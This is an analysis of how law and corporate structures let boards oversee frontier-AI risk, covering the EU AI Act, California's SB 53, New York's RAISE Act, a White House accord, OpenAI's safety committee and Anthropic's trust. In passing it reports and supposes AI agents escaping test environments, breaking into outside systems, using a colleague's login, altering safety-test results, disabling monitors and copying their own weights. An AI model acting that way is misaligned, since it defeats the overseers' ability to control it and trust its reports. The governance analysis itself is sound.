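The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can request information, demand access to a model and have a model recalled. The Act also lets it restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Directors would certainly hear about a fine of that size, but the company would pay it, and the Act's rules for these models provide no fine for directors who fail to ask questions.

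The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, a gap that matters especially for misalignment. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments, and a developer can argue that such tests fall outside the Act. Signatories of the Code promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development, so the Code covers more of this work than the Act clearly does. It's unclear how far the Commission could punish a company for breaking that part of its promise.

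### California's SB 53

California took a lighter approach, partly because a stricter bill had failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a pared-down successor, requires neither. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

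The main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, and how its internal governance ensures that it follows these processes.

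The law doesn't specify what those governance practices should be. A company could describe a board committee with a veto or a weekly meeting of executives, and either would seem to satisfy the requirement. The rule on outside assessment is similarly loose. Brookings, a think tank, says the frameworks must include independent assessments, but the statute requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, and that approach could be to use them rarely.

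SB 53 is stronger on internal use, where the AI Act is weakest. A developer's framework must cover the risk of a catastrophe from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), the legislature removed that requirement, and the summaries are now confidential. Directors could ask for these summaries, but no provision requires managers to share them.

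Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July but, as far as is known, physically injured nobody, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

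### The one place where SB 53 mentions directors

The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and large developers must give some of them a way to report those concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

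This rule is useful because it gives directors information that managers would prefer to keep from them. A research lead can tone down a risk report, but can't lawfully keep an employee's complaint out of the quarterly package. The rule also makes it harder for directors to claim that they didn't know about a problem. If three complaints in a row describe agents disabling their monitors, a court would probably treat them as red flags.

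But the channel is only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something odd may not qualify. A quarter is also a long time at a company that releases a major model every 110 days. The rule also depends on somebody deciding to report, which is less likely when AI agents do most of the work and few people read the transcripts.

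### What a broken promise costs in California

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing a report, lying about compliance and failing to follow the company's own framework. To reach the €1.5 billion EU maximum in the earlier example, California would need to prove well over a thousand violations. A large developer could easily decide that delaying a model by a month would cost more than the penalty.

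Directors may have more to fear from a shareholder suit in Delaware than from a fine in California. Shareholders could cite a broken promise as a violation of law even if California never collected a fine.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53, a year after the law passed. It describes an arrangement in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies then check what the developers claim. The report defends this approach because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

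Checking is so far the weaker part of the arrangement. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs stronger institutions for evaluating models and needs to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several basic questions remain open, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. For boards, the question about detail matters most, because directors have little to hold managers to if the state accepts a page of generalities about governance.

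The Carnegie report is sympathetic to the law, and some of its contributors now work at organizations with a stake in it, including Anthropic, which supported the bill, and the Office of Emergency Services. Stanford Law School's less sympathetic *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points to similar gaps. It scored the law against ten principles, such as accountability and governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether a disclosure law can deal with catastrophic risk. Such a law probably can't do so alone, because a published framework helps only if someone inside the company has the power to act on it, and SB 53 leaves open whether anyone does.

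### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments, made in early 2026, removed both the ban and the requirement to designate senior staff, and replaced much of the text with provisions close to California's.

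The final act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, as in California, but they have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. The act has no equivalent to California's rule on sending employees' reports to directors, so it doesn't specify a role for developers' boards in the process.

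The choice of department could matter later. The department supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules require a firm's head of information security to report to the board in writing at least once a year. The firm's highest-ranking executive must also sign a yearly statement on compliance. Officials used to these rules may well think of asking the same of AI developers, though the RAISE Act doesn't.

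Illinois has also followed California, according to Ziosi and colleagues. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across several states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. It also notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A developer's board can't be sure the state laws will survive, which is one reason the White House accord attracted so much attention.

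### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The company signatories were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

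Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
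3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It oversees their work and ensures that someone fixes what they find.

The fourth layer describes the board's role more clearly than the American state laws do. It specifies whom directors must hear from and requires them to follow up. Because the auditors must report as well as the control teams, the committee also has a chance to notice when managers describe a problem too optimistically.

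The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The deadline for boards is less firm, since each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

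This timetable creates two problems. First, a company without a suitable committee could hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets, so managers would choose the person who checks them. American law has prevented this for the financial auditors of listed companies since 2002 by making the board's audit committee responsible for hiring them. Second, the directors may have little to review. The auditors have no deadline, and even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks. An auditor who started on December 31 would probably still be working when the committee met on January 31, so the directors would have to rely mostly on management's own account.

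### Is a voluntary accord worth having?

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump argued to reporters that the models are very hard for outsiders to examine because they are so complex. Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because customers won't trust an unsafe product. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the signing as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

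Among the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg were more modest, each calling the accord "a start". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

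Critics doubt that competing companies will police themselves. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that reducing the risks will require strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. Pascal argues that the public bears much of the harm from those decisions. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began breaking into outside systems.

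That report can support either side. It suggests, as critics argue, that a developer's managers can't always be relied on to act on warnings. But the fourth layer should reduce this kind of failure, since a committee that heard directly from the control teams might have received the warnings anyway. Supporters are right that the accord's commitments are sensible, and that it got six rivals to agree to them faster than Congress could have. But the accord is likely to fail when it matters most. If an auditor's finding means delaying a model by three months, the company has a strong commercial reason to dispute the finding or narrow the next audit, and the accord gives no one outside the company the power to object.

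### How the four compare

| Instrument | Who must act | Does it name the board? | What the board must receive | Who verifies | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The Act doesn't. The Code suggests a board committee or another independent body | Assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate | Internal audit, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The EU can restrict or recall a model and fine the company up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
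| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Once, in the whistleblower rules | Employees' anonymous reports and the company's responses, at least quarterly | State officials, plus any third parties the developer chooses to use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No | Nothing specified | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
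| White House accord | Six signatories | Yes, an independent committee | Reports from control teams, internal auditors and external auditors | An internal team and an external auditor | No penalty |

These rules would help to different degrees in the earlier invented case, in which an AI agent borrowed a colleague's login and the risk staff then discovered that another agent had altered the results of a safety test. Under the EU's Code, the company should have a risk officer who doesn't work for the head of research, and an auditor to find the missing logs. Under the accord, the board committee would read about the case in the control team's next report. In California, the directors would learn of it within about three months if a member of the safety staff reported it through the anonymous channel. In New York, what the directors learned would depend on the company's own framework.

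None of the four sets a deadline for telling directors about a serious incident, though the laws set deadlines for telling the government. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, New York will allow 72 hours, and the EU's Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. An official could therefore learn that a model had copied its weights out before the board did. Boeing's directors, by comparison, were meant to hear of a serious safety incident within about a day.

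A board can close that gap itself and use California's SB 53 to make the fix legally binding. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the evaluator METR, is a template that draws on both the EU's Code and SB 53, so that a developer can write a single framework with both in mind. Directors could insist that their company's version include the accord's committee, a rule that the committee hires the external auditor, and a 24-hour limit for reporting serious incidents to the committee's chair. Once the company had published these promises, breaking them would violate SB 53.

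## What can OpenAI's safety committee see and stop?

OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee more than two years before the White House accord called for a board safety committee. The committee can halt a model's release, a power that neither California nor the EU requires a board committee to have. It is much less clear whether the committee can stop a training run, or how much it knows about the models OpenAI uses internally.

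### From advisers to overseers

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body, with 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors and five senior employees, including the heads of security and alignment science, so most members would have been reviewing their own work.

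That September the board replaced this group with a committee of four directors, none of whom worked for OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. It would also receive reports on models already in use and talk regularly with the safety teams.

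The committee took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose the change. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments. The committee remained part of the Foundation, so its members answer to the nonprofit.

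Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI must now tell California's attorney general before it makes any material change to those powers.

### What the agreements require

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only this mission. Suppose a test finds that a model conceals its actions, and a three-month delay would cost an estimated $2 billion. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost profit against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss to shareholders.

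The rule doesn't oblige directors to choose the safest option. A director could sincerely believe that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that the model would speed up medical research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows for one such argument. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI admits it publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. A director might even say the mission needs the $2 billion. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, but an outsider would struggle to prove that the director really had shareholders in mind.

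This rule makes the mission's wording matter more than it would elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. The omission probably doesn't change the directors' duty, because the California agreement uses the definition of the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation.

The agreements also let the committee require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if a model meets all of the company's thresholds. In the earlier reward-seeking example, a model that scored nine points against a threshold of ten would pass, but the committee could still hold it back, for instance because the model had probably recognised that it was being tested. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

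The committee can use these powers only if it knows what is happening. Its chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings. The chair must also receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. This stops the company from briefing its directors and leaving the chair out, but it doesn't help if managers tell neither the directors nor the chair.

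California can take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco, so these promises are easier to enforce than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation, which only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue over. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

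Suppose that OpenAI wants to release a model that may be much better at hacking than its predecessor. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision would go roughly as follows:

1. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
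3. If the model has reached the "High" level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how serious harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It has to consider both malicious users and a misaligned model acting on its own.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
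6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse it.

The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee is therefore the first body in the process that doesn't answer to the chief executive, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the committee about a release beforehand.

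The framework and the agreements also describe the committee's power differently. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions, but it is the board that can reverse them. The agreements give the committee a right of approval and the power to halt a release itself. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, when OpenAI had one main board instead of two. A committee that wanted to stop a release today would do better to cite the agreements, but an employee who read only the framework could reasonably conclude that the chief executive's approval was enough.

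In practice, the committee's role may be closer to what the agreements describe. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays, and he mentioned a "final review", which suggests that the committee normally sees major models before release.

OpenAI was supposed to review the framework at least once a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, at which the framework tells it to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. But Astra, the model that prompted the company's two-week pause in August, has now become the first to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed it there for cybersecurity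 in September and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI has since released the model.

Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could fairly answer that the framework requires it to specify safeguards but doesn't say where. However, that reading lets a company write the standard for a model it is already preparing to sell. The committee would be a natural check on this. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve its framework for launches, but under the 2025 text the advisory group reviews any changes and the company's leadership decides.

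### Training and internal use

The committee's clearest power is to halt a model's release, which comes after much of the training and internal use that OpenAI considers its riskiest work. The California agreement lets the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", which seems broad enough to cover training and internal use. But halting a release is the strongest measure the agreement mentions, so a company lawyer could argue that the committee can't stop a training run.

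The contract that creates the approval right might settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published it or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Suppose researchers find a way to make a model cheaper to run, but it also makes the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Managers could call this a research decision and never send it to the committee, although it might matter more to the risk of misalignment than anything in the eventual release report. In an interview, Kolter described the committee's remit as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on mental health, but the contract would matter more than his description in a dispute.

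Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the committee can read a training run's safety case, but senior managers hold the vetoes. If the committee found the case weak, it could object, but it's unclear whether the run would have to stop.

### Two frameworks and their penalties

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI designated this framework under SB 53, so the law's penalties cover the promises in it but not those that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

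| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | No category of its own, though it tracks AI that improves itself | A category with three levels, still mostly "exploratory" |
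| Internal use | Covers important agents that only staff use | Mainly covers public models, and internal ones in some cases |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No equivalent rule |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and demand reports | Sees material changes to the framework |
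| SB 53 penalty for a breach | No | Yes |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The criticism is right about the most dangerous models and internal use, the subjects that matter most for misalignment. The documents differ less on outside testing than they appear to, because the older promise also lets OpenAI decide when testing is worthwhile. The newer document is broader in that it covers much smaller disasters and treats loss of control as a separate risk.

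OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. Having two documents is reasonable, since a company that risked a fine for every promise would probably make fewer. But the lack of a penalty matters when halting development would be very expensive, which is also when the promise to halt is most valuable.

Even the enforceable framework leaves much to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable. The three loss-of-control levels are also loosely defined. A model at the second level can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning, but the framework gives no test score that would show this. A prosecutor would find it easier to prove that OpenAI had missed a deadline, such as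 the 30-day limit for publishing material changes.

In the best-known complaint so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A board committee could quickly check such a complaint by asking for the assessment.

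OpenAI could still face other legal consequences for breaking the Preparedness Framework. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit accuses the company of misleading the public by claiming that it kept its experiments under strict control. The state could make a similar argument about a broken published promise, though it would have to prove more than it would under SB 53.

For European purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Code of Practice gives companies some choice about where to assign it. But a parent company can usually replace its subsidiary's directors, so the Irish board is poorly placed to resist the parent's decisions.

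### How independent is the committee?

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review from October 2026. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. If all the earlier members have stayed, the safety committee has five members, three of whom sit on both boards. Those three could outvote the other two under simple majority voting.

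A director on both boards might hear in the morning that a launch is vital to the year's revenue, then have to judge its safety that afternoon without considering revenue. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the agreements offer stronger protection than earlier proposals did, but said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The agreement's remedy is annual training on the directors' duties, given by outside lawyers and the company's own compliance chief.

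Some directors have further ties to the business. *OpenAI Report Card* says that D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. These ties don't show that anyone made a bad safety decision. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

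The best argument for overlapping boards is that directors who know the company's plans can notice risks early. A separate board might learn about a new model from the news. OpenAI has largely addressed this problem by letting Kolter attend the company's meetings without a vote, so it could give other committee members the same access and keep them off the company's board.

The overlap could also matter in court. In California's lawsuit, the Foundation is a defendant alongside the company it oversees. If managers had kept warnings from the committee, the Foundation might want to say so, and the company would probably prefer that it stay silent. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

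The lack of staff may be a bigger problem than the overlap. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. When a lawyer in the *Musk v. Altman* trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company does the research and "ensures safety". Because the question was about research, his answer doesn't show that the committee has no staff support, but it is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

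In 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. A year later he co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no sign that the committee had any staff.

OpenAI could fix this quickly, because the California agreement obliges it to provide the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Employees borrowed from OpenAI would help the committee follow technical arguments, but they might hesitate to criticise managers they will work for again, so the committee also needs a few people whose pay and careers don't depend on the company.

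OpenAI has said little in public about these criticisms. In October 2025 it didn't answer questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Kolter has testified that the company didn't push back when the committee used its authority. That is encouraging, but the committee has formally requested a delay only twice, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how those requests affected it.

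### Paul Christiano joins

The agreements required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this requirement about seven weeks early, when Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. Like Kolter, Christiano can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote in them.

The appointment gave the committee a second AI researcher, one who is openly worried about the company's work. In announcing it, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down if necessary. Christiano also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior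 and results".

That standard is hard to apply to the committee because its proceedings are confidential. If Christiano argued for stopping a model and lost the vote, the public might never know. The public would know if he resigned, but the committee would then lose one of its two members who don't sit on the company's board. After each major release, the committee could publish a short statement saying whether it had approved the model and whether any member had disagreed, which would reveal few commercial secrets.

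It is also unclear whether Christiano still has a government post. Bloomberg calls him a US AI adviser in the story that *OpenAI Report Card* cites on his appointment, but he doesn't mention a government post in his own statement. If he still has one, he could be advising officials on rules for a company whose parent he helps to run. He might also see confidential information about its rivals. OpenAI could address both concerns by saying whether he has left the post and, if he hasn't, which government matters he stays out of.

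### The missing mission report

The California agreement requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October 2026, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a report. The agreement sets no exact deadline, so the company might argue that it has until the end of the year.

The agreement doesn't require the report to cover oversight, so a report could comply with it and still reveal nothing about the committee. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include the wording of the approval right, the occasions when the committee delayed a model, the committee's resources and how it learned of safety incidents. It would be especially useful to know how many people work only for the committee, and how many days passed between the first signs that agents had escaped their test environment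 and the committee hearing about it.

The critics also want to know whether the committee's rights would survive a stock-market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The Foundation owns only about 26% of the company and controls it through a special class of shares. The agreement lets the Foundation's board give up those shares, and nine of the 11 people who would make that decision are also directors of the company. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice of a change of control and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine it, but the agreement doesn't give the state a veto.

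## What can Anthropic's board and trust see and stop?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other member of staff approve most decisions about dangerous models. The company's published safety policy mentions no committee that can halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. The main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect most of its directors. The trust can therefore change who oversees Anthropic's managers, but it has no general power to overrule them.

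### Who elects the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it argues that this status allows directors to weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone outside the company except shareholders. To address this, it created the trust, with a special share that carries the right to vote for directors but no claim on profits.

Since the stock-market listing in November 2026, that class of share has been one of five. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes them as follows.

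| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
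| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' share and the trust's share can together fill every board seat. The founders have no vote on the trust's directors, and the trust has no vote on the remaining directors or on general matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns public investors they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

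The founders' share of the vote far exceeds their stake in the company. The seven own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or 1.7 billion in all. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders own about a tenth. Their ordinary shares also carry votes, so they have at least 55% of the general vote if they all agree. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with about 2% of the company, but they would keep the 50.1%.

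This power has two limits. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes. The special share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the board's seats, but a vacancy can leave the trust's directors without a majority of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board just before the listing. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). The charter in force at the time let the chief executive,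 Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have won a vote that split along those lines until the trust filled its fourth seat.

### What the trust can do with its majority

The prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Suppose the trustees learn that a new model seems to conceal its actions, and that the chief executive wants to release it next week. They can advise him against it or urge the directors to intervene. The directors can stop the release, because Delaware law puts a company's board in charge of its business. If the directors won't, the trustees can replace those the trust elected, but the new directors would have only days to understand the problem.

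The directors also owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement rather than act as the trust's delegates. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they must weigh shareholders' losses against the public benefit even on safety questions. The prospectus defines the public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this leaves the company wide leeway to decide whether it is succeeding. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

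The trust has a right to advance warning of some decisions. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or before a majority of the shares changed hands. These events are rare. What the trustees and directors learn about ordinary training runs and releases depends mostly on the company's safety policy.

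### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. It used to include a promise to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level of dangerous capability before the safeguards Anthropic had specified for that level were ready. That promise would have settled some of these decisions in advance.

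*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, from October 2024, was much looser, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. That version also reduced the board's role in testing. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because it thought the best ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

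Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, removed the promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On misalignment, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. In its risk reports, it plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

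Anthropic's duty to delay remains in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither rule applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which managers will feel most pressure to hurry. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it did with a release in November 2026.

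### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Williams and Freund report a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

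Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

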